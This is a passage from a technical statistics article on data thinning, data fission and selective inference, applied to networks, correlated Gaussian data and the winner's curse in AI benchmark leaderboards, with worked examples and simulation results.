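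Their general method uses the observation as the parameter of a new random draw. Suppose a waiting time X follows an exponential distribution with unknown rate θ. The analyst draws B Poisson counts, each with mean X, as the training part, and keeps X itself as the test part. If the counts add up to s, then X given the counts follows a gamma distribution with shape 1 + s and rate θ + B, where only θ is unknown. A larger B puts more information into the training part.

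For a pass or fail, the steps are:

1. Choose a flip probability γ between 0 and 0.5.
2. Make the training part by flipping each outcome, from pass to fail or from fail to pass, with probability γ.
3. Keep the original outcomes as the test part.
4. Choose a system using the training part, then evaluate it using the probability of each original outcome given its flipped version.

The test part contains all the original data, so step 4 has to provide the protection that independence provides in thinning. Step 4 follows the principle, described in Neufeld and colleagues' 2026 review, that an analyst may use overlapping data to choose a question and answer it, provided the answer is conditional on whatever determined the choice.

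Suppose the pass rate is 0.8 and γ is 0.2. On average, 1,000 outcomes divide as follows.

| | Pass in training part | Fail in training part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally a pass | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Originally a fail | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

If the score in the training part is a pass, the probability that the original score was a pass is 640/680, or 0.94. If it is a fail, that probability is 160/320, or 0.50.

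The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a pass divided by the probability of a fail. A pass in the training part multiplies the original odds by (1 − γ)/γ, and a fail divides them by the same number. Here the original odds and the multiplier are both 4, so the odds become 16 after a pass (a probability of 0.94) and 1 after a fail (0.50). An analyst who observes these conditional pass rates can reverse the multiplication to recover the original pass probability of 0.8.

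This reversal removes the winner's curse. For example, if several systems each have a 0.8 probability of passing each of 500 items, a typical system will have 340 passes in its training part, but the developer might pick one with 360. Its original outcomes will contain about 0.94 × 360 + 0.50 × 140, or 409 passes, a score of 81.8%. That is too high, even though the developer never looked at the original outcomes when choosing the system. But the originals are passes for about 94% of the 360 training passes and half of the 140 training fails, and both rates convert back to 80%.

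### Fission in networks

*Post-selection inference with a single realization of a network* (Ancell, Witten and Kessler, 2026) applies this method to networks. A network records which pairs of nodes have a link, such as which people know one another. An analyst may sort the nodes into communities and then estimate how common links are within one of them. As with clusters of cells, using the same data for both steps exaggerates the estimate. Setting some nodes aside would not help if the communities have to include every node.

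Ancell and colleagues flip each link, or absence of a link, with probability γ. They find communities in the flipped network, then use the original network, conditional on the flipped one, to estimate how common links are. For links that are counts or normally distributed measurements, they use thinning instead.

The target is the average link probability within a community, which is hard to isolate after fission. Reversing fission's change to the odds recovers a single probability, but generally not an average of different ones. For example, suppose two pairs of nodes have link probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and both pairs have a link in the training network. With γ = 0.2, the conditional probabilities are 0.97 and 0.63, which average 0.80. Converting 0.80 back gives 0.50, but the true average is 0.60.

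Ancell and colleagues therefore estimate a substitute for the true average. Within each community, they split the pairs by whether they have a link in the training network, convert each group's average back to a link probability, and average the two results, weighted by group size. The substitute equals the true average when all pairs within each group have the same link probability, and it approaches the true average as γ approaches 0.5. Confidence intervals for the substitute are valid in large networks if the link probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

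The errors in the two groups can also cancel. Suppose a large community, chosen without regard to the flips, has link probabilities of 0.9 for half its pairs and 0.3 for the rest. The average link probability is about 0.70 for pairs with a training link and about 0.48 for pairs without one. The conversion gives 0.60 for both groups, which is the correct average for the community but not for either group. If the community is selected from the flipped network, the errors may no longer cancel, so the method needs testing.

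Ancell and colleagues tested this on 5,000 simulated networks, each with 200 nodes in five equal communities. The link probability was 0.75 within a community and 0.5 between communities. They set γ to 0.25, used a standard clustering algorithm to find communities, and varied how many it looked for, including wrong numbers. Intervals based on fission contained the true average link probability of the first estimated community as often as intended. Ordinary intervals, which used the same network to find the communities and to measure them, contained it less often than intended.

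In a harder simulation, the researchers gave every pair its own link probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. There were no communities to find, and the large differences between pairs should have made the substitute a poor approximation. Coverage was still close to the intended level. This is encouraging for benchmarks, where items vary widely in difficulty, although the researchers had no general guarantee for the true average in this case.

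They also studied a real network of 62 bottlenose dolphins in Doubtful Sound, New Zealand, where two dolphins were linked if they regularly associated. For each value of γ, they repeated the fission 500 times, found two communities each time, and averaged the 90% intervals for the link rate within communities minus the rate between them. At intermediate values of γ, the averaged interval was entirely above zero, so the communities appeared to reflect real structure. When γ was near 0.5, the training network was mostly noise and the communities were poorly separated. When γ was near 0, the test part had little information and the interval was wide enough to include zero.

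### From networks to benchmark tables

A table of pass/fail scores resembles a network in which each pass links a system to an item. A developer with one run per entry could flip each entry with probability γ and use the flipped table to pick a system, or to find a group of items on which one system does unusually well. The developer would then evaluate that choice using the original table, conditional on the flipped one. Every system and item would appear in both parts. This extrapolates from the network study, which did not test benchmark tables.

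The network method assumes that links are independent, though each may have its own probability. A benchmark table can meet this assumption if the goal is to estimate performance on the same items, whose pass probabilities are fixed.

The assumption fails if the target is performance on new items. Each item's difficulty is then random and affects every system that attempts the item, so the entries in a column are dependent. Suppose that half the items have a pass probability of 0.9 and half 0.3, and that the same items are easy for systems A and B. With γ = 0.2, if B has a pass in the training part, the formula gives a probability of 0.86 that B's original outcome was a pass. But the correct probability also depends on A's result on the same item. It is 0.90 if A has a pass in the training part and 0.79 if A has a fail. A developer who chose between A and B using the flipped table used both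 entries, so a formula based on only one of them is wrong.

### The costs of fission

Ordinary software gives wrong answers if the analyst runs it on the test part. Leiner and colleagues illustrated pass/fail fission with logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of predictors. They selected predictors using the flipped outcomes, then fitted a standard model to the original ones. In their 2024 discussion, Neufeld and colleagues repeated this on 2,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 outcomes and 50 predictors with no effect. The method did not control the rate of false positives, because it ignored the link between the original and flipped outcomes.

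Their remedy is to include an offset, a fixed term for each observation, which standard software allows. Fission multiplies or divides the odds by a known number, so the offset adds or subtracts the logarithm of that number. With γ = 0.2, the offset is log 4 after a training pass and −log 4 after a training fail. In another 2,000 simulated datasets, in which three predictors mattered, the 95% intervals for the selected predictors contained the true values 94% to 95% of the time. When the method selected an irrelevant predictor, it wrongly declared that predictor significant 5% of the time, as intended.

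The offset solves the problem for logistic regression because the offset and the model's parameters are both on the log-odds scale. A benchmark score, like the quantity estimated in the network study, is an average of probabilities, so a developer needs either a substitute like the one Ancell and colleagues use or a logistic model that correctly describes how pass rates differ between items.

Fission also prevents the developer from setting the information split precisely, because the training part's share depends on the unknown pass rate. In thinning, five of ten runs hold half of the information whatever the pass rate. In fission with γ = 0.2, the training part holds 36% of the Fisher information about a pass rate of 0.5, 26% if the pass rate is 0.8, and 10% if it is 0.95. At a pass rate of 0.95, 1,000 outcomes produce about 230 fails in the training part, and about 190 of those are passes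 that were flipped. On a benchmark that most systems nearly solve, the flips would hide most of the failures that distinguish one system from another.

The information left for testing also depends on how the flips turn out. At a pass rate of 0.8, an original outcome contributes about 4.5 times as much information after a training fail as after a training pass, because it is harder to predict after a fail. When a system is selected for its many training passes, less information therefore tends to remain for evaluating it.

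A second run of every item would avoid these drawbacks, provided the runs are independent. The developer could choose a system using the first run and evaluate it on the second with ordinary software. For a benchmark, fission is therefore mainly useful when nobody can repeat the runs, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model.

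## Correlated observations: when independent parts exist and when they cannot

Hivert and colleagues thinned each gene's count separately, and the method failed mainly because the training part of one gene's count was still correlated with the test part of another's. The remedy is to treat the whole dataset as a single observation, a vector with one entry per measurement, and to split that vector.

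### Noise with a matching covariance

Suppose the vector X follows a multivariate normal (or Gaussian) distribution, which means that every weighted sum of its entries is normal. Write μ for its vector of means and Σ for its covariance matrix, which has the variances of the entries on its diagonal and their pairwise covariances elsewhere. The analyst draws a noise vector Z, independent of X, with mean zero and covariance matrix ε(1 − ε)Σ, and sets

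X₁ = εX + Z and X₂ = (1 − ε)X − Z.

Now take any entry i of the training part and any entry j of the test part. The data contribute ε(1 − ε)Σᵢⱼ to their covariance. The noise enters the two parts with opposite signs, so it contributes the same amount with a minus sign:

Cov(X₁ᵢ, X₂ⱼ) = ε(1 − ε)Σᵢⱼ − ε(1 − ε)Σᵢⱼ = 0.

When i and j are the same, this is the calculation for a single normal score. When they differ, the noise in the two entries must have the same correlation as the data in those entries. All the covariances between the parts are then zero, and because the parts are jointly normal, they are independent. The training part has mean εμ and covariance εΣ, and the test part has mean (1 − ε)μ and covariance (1 − ε)Σ. Neufeld and colleagues' 2023 paper includes this method, which requires the analyst to know all of Σ.

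### Thinning 100 correlated items one by one

Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions about one long document, and each answer receives a normally distributed score with variance 1. Suppose also that any two scores have a correlation of 0.5, since a system that happens to misread the document will do badly on many questions. The evaluator wants to know how the system handles documents in general, so a lucky or unlucky reading of this one counts as chance error.

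An analyst who overlooks the correlation will thin each score separately. With ε = 0.5, each item gets its own independent noise with variance 0.25. An item's training and test parts each have variance 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.5. The noise terms for different items are independent, so the covariance between one item's training part and another's test part is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and their correlation is 0.125/0.5 = 0.25. The correlation between the two parts of the same item is zero.

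These figures look harmless, but the evaluator will use the averages. The covariance between the average of the training parts and the average of the test parts is the mean of all 10,000 covariances between an item in one part and an item in the other. Of these, 9,900 equal 0.125 and 100 equal zero, so the covariance is 0.99 × 0.125 = 0.12375. The variance of either average includes the same 9,900 terms, plus 100 variances of 0.5, which gives 0.12375 + 0.005 = 0.12875. The correlation between the averages is therefore

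0.12375/0.12875 = 0.96.

On average, about 96% of the chance error in the training mean will recur in the test mean. If a developer chooses a system because it happened to read this document well, the test part will confirm the choice.

As with totals of repeated runs, averaging removes the independent noise but not the shared error. The average of 100 independent noise terms has a variance of only 0.0025. To cancel the shared error, it would need a variance of 0.126, about 50 times as much. For n items with pairwise correlation ρ, thinned one by one at ε = 0.5, the correlation between the averages is

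(n − 1)ρ / (2 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Number of items | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With 500 items, a correlation of 0.01 between items, which would be hard to notice in any pair, produces a correlation of 0.71 between the averages of the two parts. This second correlation is even higher for larger benchmarks.

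The analyst can easily produce the correct noise in this example by drawing one number with variance 0.125 for all items to share, then adding a separate draw with variance 0.125 for each item. Each item's noise then has a variance of 0.25, and any two items' noise has a covariance of 0.125, as the recipe requires. The resulting parts are independent, but each holds little information. The average of the 100 original scores has a variance of 0.505, so it is about as informative as two independent items. After thinning, each part is about as informative as one.

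### Estimating the covariance from independent groups

Analysts seldom know Σ, but they can estimate it if the dataset contains many independent groups with the same correlation pattern. Lei, Zhang and Cao (2026) do this in *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* for data that follow people over time. Each participant has their own starting level and rate of change, so repeated measurements of one person are correlated, while different people are independent. The researchers want to find which baseline characteristics predict the level or growth of an outcome, and then give confidence intervals for those characteristics.

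They put all the outcomes into one vector Y and draw noise W with the same covariance matrix Σ. They use Y + τW to select characteristics and Y − W/τ to compute the intervals. The factors of τ cancel, so the covariance between the two vectors is Σ − Σ = 0. The positive number τ controls how the information is divided between the two steps, and τ = 1 gives half to each.

In their model, four numbers determine Σ: the variance of the starting levels, the variance of the growth rates, their covariance, and the variance of the measurement error. An analyst can estimate these reasonably well from a few hundred participants. But the estimates come from the same outcomes that the analyst will split, so the two parts are no longer exactly independent.

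Lei and colleagues prove that this dependence becomes negligible in large samples if the analyst estimates the covariance from a pilot group of participants. The pilot group must grow as the study grows, but make up an ever smaller share of it. Its members still contribute to both parts. The proof also assumes that the outcomes are normal and that the covariance has the right form. In their simulations, they estimated the covariance from all the participants, which is more convenient but not covered by the proof.

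The method still worked well in simulations with 200 to 1,000 participants and 100 to 500 candidate characteristics, with 500 datasets for each setting. A neural network or a decision tree selected the characteristics. The 95% intervals were for the best linear approximation that used those characteristics, so they could be valid even if the selection was poor. In most settings, they contained the right value about 95% of the time, as did intervals from assigning half of the participants to each step. Ordinary intervals, which used the same outcomes for both steps, contained the right value much less than 95% of the time when effects were weak, and adding participants did not solve the problem.

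Adding noise generally identified the relevant characteristics more accurately and gave shorter intervals than dividing the participants did. One likely reason is that both steps could use all the participants' baseline characteristics.

The researchers also analysed 6,087 mathematics scores from 1,309 American students followed from seventh to twelfth grade, with 51 candidate characteristics. The neural network selected four characteristics when it used every student's noisy scores, and two when it used the original scores of half the students. Nobody knows which characteristics matter, so this example does not show which selection was better. Lei and colleagues consider it simpler and more robust to divide the participants when the normal model or the covariance structure is in doubt.

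### Data on a network

Some datasets have no independent groups because everything in them is connected. *Graph Fission and Cross-Validation* (Leiner and Ramdas, 2024) studies networks with a single measurement at each node, such as the number of taxi passengers who get out at each street junction. Its method, graph fission, makes several versions of the network with the same nodes and links but independent noise in the measurements. An analyst can then cross-validate with these versions.

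Neighbouring nodes can resemble each other because their true values are similar or because their chance errors are correlated. Similar true values cause no difficulty, since thinning works for any set of means. Correlated errors require the full covariance matrix, which a map of the links does not provide, because it shows which nodes are neighbours but not how strongly their errors are correlated. Leiner and Ramdas give a recipe for correlated errors with a known covariance matrix, but their simulations use independent errors.

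One simulation, which estimated a trend across a 10-by-10 grid, compared graph fission with a more familiar approach that hides some of the nodes and predicts each from the average of its neighbours. The two performed about equally well when the true values changed smoothly. Graph fission did better when the values jumped from one node to the next, because a node's neighbours were then a poor guide to its value.

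An unknown variance caused problems for confidence intervals even when the errors were independent, so Leiner and Ramdas used dependent parts instead. They added noise to the measurements, chose a model using the noisy version, and computed intervals from the original measurements conditional on the noisy ones. This calculation also depends on the unknown variance, so they used a low and a high estimate and widened the interval to allow for both. Over 500 trials, these intervals reached their 90% coverage target, while intervals based on a single variance estimate contained the true value far too rarely. The wider intervals do not shrink to zero width as the network grows unless the low and high estimates converge.

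The researchers then applied the method to 3,874 junctions in Manhattan during the Pride parade of June 2011. The intervals correctly showed far fewer taxi drop-offs than usual on the roads the parade had closed. This confirms that the method can detect a large, known effect, but gives little evidence about its accuracy at the other junctions.

### The impossibility theorem

Splitting a single Gaussian vector into independent, informative parts requires information about its covariance. *Decomposing Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2024) considers one draw X, with at least two entries, from a multivariate normal distribution whose covariance matrix Σ is unknown and could be any covariance matrix. It proves that no procedure can divide X into two or more parts that are independent whatever Σ is, that together restore X, and that each carry information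 about the unknown parameters.

The proof begins by giving the analyst some help. Suppose the means are known, so that the analyst can subtract them. If splitting is impossible even then, it is also impossible when the means are unknown. All the information about Σ now lies in the table of products of the entries. For a vector with entries a and b, this table is

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | a² | ab |
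| **b** | ab | b² |

If we could split the vector into independent parts that together restore it, we could do the same for this table, so it is enough to show that the table has no such split.

The table follows a Wishart distribution, the distribution of sums of such tables from independent normal vectors. Dharamshi and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for families of this type, the parts must recombine by addition. The same result rules out thinning a pass or fail. Splitting the table would therefore require it to be the sum of two independent random tables, which a classical theorem shows is impossible for the table of a single vector.

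As a small example, the table made from a vector (a, b) has diagonal entries a² and b² and off-diagonal entry ab, so the product of the diagonal entries always equals the square of the off-diagonal entry. The vector (1, 2) gives 1 and 4 on the diagonal, the vector (2, 1) gives 4 and 1, and both give 2 off the diagonal. Adding the two tables gives 5 and 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it, so the product of the diagonal entries is 25, but the square of the off-diagonal entry is 16. The sum has the right form only if the two vectors have the same ratio of b to a. That ratio varies at random from one draw of X to the next, so two independent parts cannot match it every time.

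With a single entry there is no ratio to match. If its mean is known, the analyst can multiply its squared deviation from the mean by a random fraction to produce independent parts that are informative about the variance. An analyst with a longer vector and known means could discard every entry but one and do the same. This does not contradict the theorem, because the parts would not restore the vector. This method is of little use for evaluation, where the evaluator usually wants to learn the mean.

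The theorem means that no general-purpose method can thin a single set of correlated benchmark scores. A vector of 500 scores has 125,250 variances and covariances. If nothing is known about them, an analyst cannot tell from that one vector whether the system is good or a lucky error raised all its scores together. The theorem does not apply when the analyst knows the covariance matrix Σ, can restrict it, has several independent copies of the vector, or accepts dependent parts.

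### Several copies of the vector

Two independent copies are enough, because each can serve as the noise for the other. Let a and b be independent vectors with the same mean μ and the same unknown covariance matrix Σ. Choose an angle with cosine c and sine s, and set

Y₁ = ca + sb and Y₂ = sa − cb.

The covariance between the new vectors is csΣ − csΣ = 0, so they are independent. Each has covariance (c² + s²)Σ = Σ. The analyst does not need to know Σ, because b already has the covariance required for the noise.

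The angle controls how much information about the mean each part receives. An angle of zero leaves one original copy in each part (with its sign reversed in the test part), which is ordinary sample splitting. In general, Y₁ receives a share of (c + s)²/2, so an angle of 15 degrees gives 75% to the training part and 25% to the test part. Sample splitting with two copies can only give 50% to each. At 45 degrees, Y₁ is proportional to the sum of the copies and Y₂ to their difference. The difference has mean zero, so it contains no information about μ, but it still contains half of the information about Σ.

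Dharamshi and colleagues extend this to any number of copies by stacking them as the rows of a matrix and rotating the rows. Some rotations give every new row the original mean. With three copies, there are only three ways to split the originals into two parts but infinitely many suitable rotations. The number of independent parts still cannot exceed the number of copies.

Each copy must include a new draw of everything the evaluator treats as random, so ten separate runs on one document count as ten copies only if the evaluator cares about that document alone.

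Rotation also works when the original copies are no longer available. A data bank may protect people's privacy by releasing only the mean and covariance matrix of their genetic measurements. *Thinning a Wishart Random Matrix* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) shows how to create independent parts from these two summaries and the number of people, n. The method factors the covariance matrix into a set of rows, rotates the rows at random, and adds the mean. The resulting n artificial rows have exactly the published mean and covariance, and follow the same distribution as measurements from n independent people. The analyst can then divide the rows as usual.

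This is possible because the sample mean and covariance matrix are sufficient when the data are normal. Given their values, every rotation of the rows that preserves them is equally likely to be the original data, whatever the true μ and Σ are. Dharamshi and colleagues tested this on ten simulated datasets, each with 250 observations of ten variables. They used cross-validation to tune a model of how the variables were related, and in every dataset the artificial rows led to about the same setting as the original rows.

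The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem. A covariance matrix from many observations is built from a sum of product tables, one per observation, and an analyst can divide that sum into smaller sums. A single vector gives only one table, which cannot be divided further.

### Gaussian fission

For a single vector with unknown covariance, Dharamshi and colleagues use dependent parts. The analyst chooses a covariance matrix Σ′, draws noise W from a normal distribution with that covariance and mean zero, and sets

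X₁ = (X + W)/√2 and X₂ = (X − W)/√2.

The covariance between the parts is (Σ − Σ′)/2, which is zero only if the analyst happened to choose the right matrix. As in fission of passes and fails, the analyst must therefore evaluate the test part conditional on the training part. Given X₁, the test part X₂ is normal with mean

μ/√2 + (Σ − Σ′)(Σ + Σ′)⁻¹(X₁ − μ/√2).

The second term is the amount of the training part's chance error that should recur in the test part. Suppose a single entry has a true variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1. The multiplier is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), so half of the error should recur. An analyst who treated the parts as independent would mistake this recurring error for confirmation.

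The conditional likelihood is the probability density of the observed X₂ given X₁ under a particular model. An analyst can fit several models to X₁ and choose the one with the highest conditional likelihood, or use X₁ to choose a hypothesis and then test it with the conditional distribution of X₂ given X₁.

The analyst can make the parts without knowing Σ but needs it to evaluate them, because Σ appears in the formula. A single vector is not enough to estimate an unrestricted covariance matrix well, so in practice the analyst has to assume a structure with few unknown parameters. Dharamshi and colleagues recommend independent noise with equal variance for every entry, which keeps the calculations manageable. As in pass/fail fission, the analyst can only roughly control the share of information in each part.

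They tested the method on simulated matrices with 25 rows and 100 columns, which represented 25 electrodes recorded at 100 moments. Each dataset was one matrix. Consecutive moments had a correlation of 0.9, so the columns could not serve as independent copies. The rows were unrelated. The procedure selected the pair of rows with the largest estimated covariance from the 300 possible pairs, then tested whether that pair's true covariance was zero.

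The researchers compared three tests on 1,000 matrices. The first, a naive test, used the full matrix both to choose the pair and to test it. The second chose the pair with X₁ and tested it with X₂, but ignored the dependence between the parts. Both produced too many false positives. The third, based on the conditional distribution, kept false positives at the intended rate.

To check whether the conditional test could detect real relationships, the researchers gave the first two rows a correlation between −0.9 and 0.9. The procedure chose this pair more often, and the test confirmed it more often, when the correlation was stronger. Putting more information into the training part improved the choice but weakened the test. In all these simulations the analysts' model had the correct structure, so the results do not show how the test performs when the structure is wrong.

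Dharamshi and colleagues then analysed one second of electrical brain activity from one person, recorded by 64 electrodes at 256 moments, to group electrodes with related signals. They assumed that the correlation between two moments falls by a constant factor with each step in time, at the same rate for every electrode. They estimated the correlations between electrodes from X₁ and used them to build 64 possible groupings, from a single cluster to a separate cluster for each electrode. For each grouping, they set the correlations between clusters to zero and calculated the conditional likelihood of X₂.

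The likelihood was highest with five clusters. Three large ones covered the left, the front right and the back of the head, and two small ones lay near the centre right. Clusters of neighbouring electrodes are plausible, but there was no independent record of the true clusters to compare them with. Sample splitting could not have produced this analysis from a single recording, but the conclusion depends on the assumed pattern of correlation over time.

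### Whether structural assumptions help

The theorem covers covariance matrices that could take any form, so an assumption that restricts the form can avoid it, though the resulting split may not be useful. For example, an analyst could assume that the scores on the 100 questions about one document all have the same unknown mean, variance and correlation with one another. The average score is then independent of the deviations from it, whatever the correlation is. The analyst could put the average in the training part and the deviations in the test part. This split avoids the theorem because the parts are independent, together restore the data and each carry some information.

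But the deviations contain no information about the mean. All of that information is in the average, which is a single normal observation with unknown mean and variance, and no method can thin such an observation. Assuming equal correlation therefore does not help an evaluator who wants to test the system's average score.

The assumption becomes useful when there are many groups. If the benchmark instead has 20 independent documents with five questions on each, the documents act as 20 independent copies of a five-question group. The analyst can estimate the variance and correlation from them, as Lei and colleagues did with participants, although 20 is a small number for this. In the brain recording, the assumption that correlation fades as moments get further apart plays a similar role, because distant stretches of the recording then provide nearly independent evidence about how the electrodes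 are related.

If the assumed covariance is wrong, the parts remain dependent, just as they do when the assumed variance of a single score is wrong. When the analyst adds noise based on an assumed covariance matrix S but the true matrix is Σ, the parts have covariance ε(1 − ε)(Σ − S).

A small mistake can matter a great deal. Suppose that the analyst correctly assumes a correlation of 0.5 between questions on the same document, but wrongly assumes that questions on different documents are uncorrelated. In fact, all the questions used one randomly chosen prompt template, which suits some systems better than others and gives questions on different documents a correlation of 0.05. The true variance of the average score is

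(1 + 4 × 0.5 + 95 × 0.05)/100 = 0.0775,

since each question shares its document with four others and is on a different document from 95. The assumed variance is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/100, or 0.03. With ε = 0.5, the averages of the two parts have a correlation of (0.0775 − 0.03)/(0.0775 + 0.03), or 0.44. Yet a question in the training part has a correlation of only 0.025 with a question on another document in the test part.

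Overestimating the correlation also causes errors. If the true correlation is 0.2 within documents and zero between them, noise designed for a correlation of 0.5 gives the two averages a correlation of −0.25. The test part will then tend to underestimate the winner. Gaussian fission is no safer, because an analyst who assumes the wrong structure will calculate the wrong conditional distribution.

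An evaluator who assigns whole documents to one part or the other doesn't need to know the correlation within documents. But the template still affects both parts, which gives the averages of two halves with ten documents each a correlation of about 0.48. The evaluator cannot detect this problem from these 100 scores alone, because a favorable template raises all of them together, just as greater ability would. To separate the two effects, the evaluator has to run the system with other templates.

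## Choosing the best system from benchmark averages

A leaderboard usually rests on several hundred items, each of which gives a vector of scores, one per system. If the items are independent, an analyst can use these vectors to estimate the covariance of the systems' averages and then thin the averages (split them into independent parts), even though a single pass or fail can't be thinned. The analyst needs many items because no method can split a single vector of correlated scores into independent parts if nothing is known about its covariance.

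### Why averages can be thinned approximately

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent quantities is approximately normal whatever distribution each one has, as long as no few of them dominate. The theorem also covers several systems at once. Write Yᵢ for the vector of all the systems' scores on item i, Ȳ for the vector of their averages over N items, and V for the covariance matrix of Ȳ. The analyst estimates V by

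V̂ = (1/N²) Σ (Yᵢ − Ȳ)(Yᵢ − Ȳ)ᵀ.

For systems A and B, this means multiplying A's deviation from its average on each item by B's deviation on the same item, adding up the products and dividing by N². The analyst then draws a noise vector Z from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance V̂, and sets

training part = Ȳ + Z and test part = Ȳ − Z.

On average, the covariance between the parts is V − V̂, which is close to zero. This is the Gaussian recipe with ε = 0.5, except that both parts are already on the original scale.

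When the data cannot be thinned, inference based on an approximately normal statistic can still be valid in large samples. In their 2026 review, Neufeld and colleagues credit such results to Rasines and Young, Lei (2025), and Perry and colleagues (2026).

Having to estimate the variance weakens thinning when there are few observations, but it matters much less with 500 independent items. A 5% error in the variance produces a correlation of only about 0.025 between the two parts.

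The normal approximation is less accurate near the top of the scale. The leading system on Tau2 Telecom, a set of 114 simulated customer-service tasks, scored 98.25%, the equivalent of two failures, which is too few for thinning to be reliable. If each task were a single pass or fail, the standard error would be 1.2 points, and the normal approximation would put about 8% of its probability above 100%.

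### A leaderboard with three systems

Suppose that systems A, B and C each attempt the 500 items four times, and that each average has a standard error of 1.6 points for new items, as in the earlier example. A and B find the same items easy, while C shares only some of their strengths. The estimated covariance matrix, in squared percentage points, is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2.55 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
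| **B** | 1.80 | 2.55 | 0.90 |
| **C** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.55 |

One draw of noise with this covariance might give the following results.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 62.0 | 61.4 | 59.5 |
| Noise | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Training part (score plus noise) | 60.9 | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| Test part (score minus noise) | 63.1 | 61.5 | 58.7 |

B has the highest training score, so the developer chooses B and reports its test score of 61.5%. The variance of that score is twice 2.55, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a 90% interval from 57.8% to 65.2%. A did better in the test part, but the developer cannot switch to A for that reason, since that would use the test part to make the choice.

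The noise also makes the choice less reliable. If A is truly one point better than B, A will beat B about 79% of the time on the original scores, but only about 72% on the training part. The developer can add less noise to the training part by using Ȳ + τZ to choose and Ȳ − Z/τ to evaluate, with τ below 1. At τ = 0.5, the training part has 80% of the information and A wins 77% of the time, but the standard error of the test score rises to 3.6 points.

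### Halving the items is a special case

There is a way to draw the noise without calculating the covariance matrix. The analyst draws an independent standard normal number ζᵢ for each item, uses the same number for every system, and sets

Z = (1/N) Σ ζᵢ (Yᵢ − Ȳ).

Given the scores, this noise has covariance exactly V̂. If the analyst replaces the normal numbers with +1 for a random half of the items and −1 for the rest, the training part is the average over the +1 items and the test part is the average over the −1 items. Ordinary sample splitting is therefore the same procedure with different random numbers, which is why equal noise reduces precision as much as halving the number of items does.

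A developer who has the item-level results therefore gains little from thinning the averages. Thinning would be more useful when only a summary is available, but the summary must include the covariances between systems. Leaderboards that publish only a score and a standard error for each system don't provide them.

Assuming that the covariances are zero can do more harm than not thinning at all. If A and B are truly equal, the higher of their original scores overstates the winner's true score by 0.49 points on average. If the analyst thins each score with its own independent noise, the test part understates it by 0.56 points. The errors in the two original scores mostly rise and fall together, but the independent noise doesn't, so thinning adds too much noise to the difference between the scores. A system that wins because of this excess noise then loses the same amount in the test part.

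### Where dependence enters

Correlation between systems on the same item is therefore harmless if the analyst estimates it. The scores on each item show how the systems vary together, and using the same number ζᵢ for every system on item i reproduces that pattern in the noise.

The formula for V̂ assumes that items are uncorrelated. Suppose the 500 items are five questions on each of 100 passages, and a system's scores on any two questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.25. The true variance of the system's average score is then twice the estimate, and the training and test parts have a correlation of 1/3. Splitting the questions at random gives the same correlation.

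To fix this, the analyst treats each passage as one independent unit and draws one ζ for all its questions, just as a developer splitting the data would keep a passage's questions together. The sample size is then the number of passages. With 12 passages, an estimated variance has a relative standard error of about 43%, even if the passages are of equal size and their totals are normally distributed.

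Dependence between the training and test parts biases the winner's test score only if it affects the ranking. If a hard passage lowers every system's score by the same amount, it cannot help one system beat another, so the winner's test score is still right on average, though its standard error is too small. If A's training data helps with the passage and B's doesn't, A may win because of that passage and then do well on the test questions about it. A's test score is then too high on average, which is the winner's curse that the split was meant to remove.

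### Using all the items and correcting the score

A developer can also choose with all the items and correct the winner's score afterwards. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the permitted error rate by the number of systems, which widens the interval to allow for every system that might have won. For three systems, the 90% interval around A's original score would be 62.0 ± 3.4, slightly narrower than the ± 3.7 from thinning. The two methods give equal widths for five systems, and thinning gives the narrower interval for more than five.

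However, the Bonferroni guarantee holds only on average over all outcomes. In the simulation where one candidate had a true value of 4 and the rest had true values of zero, Neufeld and colleagues found that the Bonferroni intervals contained the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate won.

They also describe an exact method that uses all the data for both steps. If the scores are independent and normal, the winner's score, given the runner-up's, follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. An interval based on this distribution has the right coverage whichever system wins. It is close to the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead, but it becomes extremely wide when the top two scores are close, and its expected width is infinite. Leaderboard readers most need a useful interval when scores are close,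 as on SWE-bench Verified, where the two leaders were tied.

Xu and colleagues instead estimate the bias and subtract it. Their method, the Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER), uses a bootstrap, which means drawing new datasets from the observed one to see how much the results vary. For the 173 systems and 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the systems' results on each task together.
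2. Find the system with the highest score on these tasks, and subtract its score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck has more influence on 268 tasks than on 500.

The resamples use fewer than 500 tasks because the observed gaps between equally good systems are due to chance. Full-size resamples would reproduce those gaps as if they were real differences, so the observed leader would win too often and the bias would be underestimated. Smaller resamples are noisy enough to change the order of equally good systems. If they are too small, they also change the order of systems that really differ, and the correction becomes too large.

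The estimated inflation for first place was 1.12 points. Because two systems shared the lead, each received the average of the corrections for first and second place, 0.90 points. The ranking was also uncertain, as the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples and the third system in 26.4%.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, with 988 prompts, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, with 81 systems and only 50 tasks. It exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. If the leading systems are truly tied, halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks, so SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce its inflation to half a point.

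### How well the bootstrap correction works

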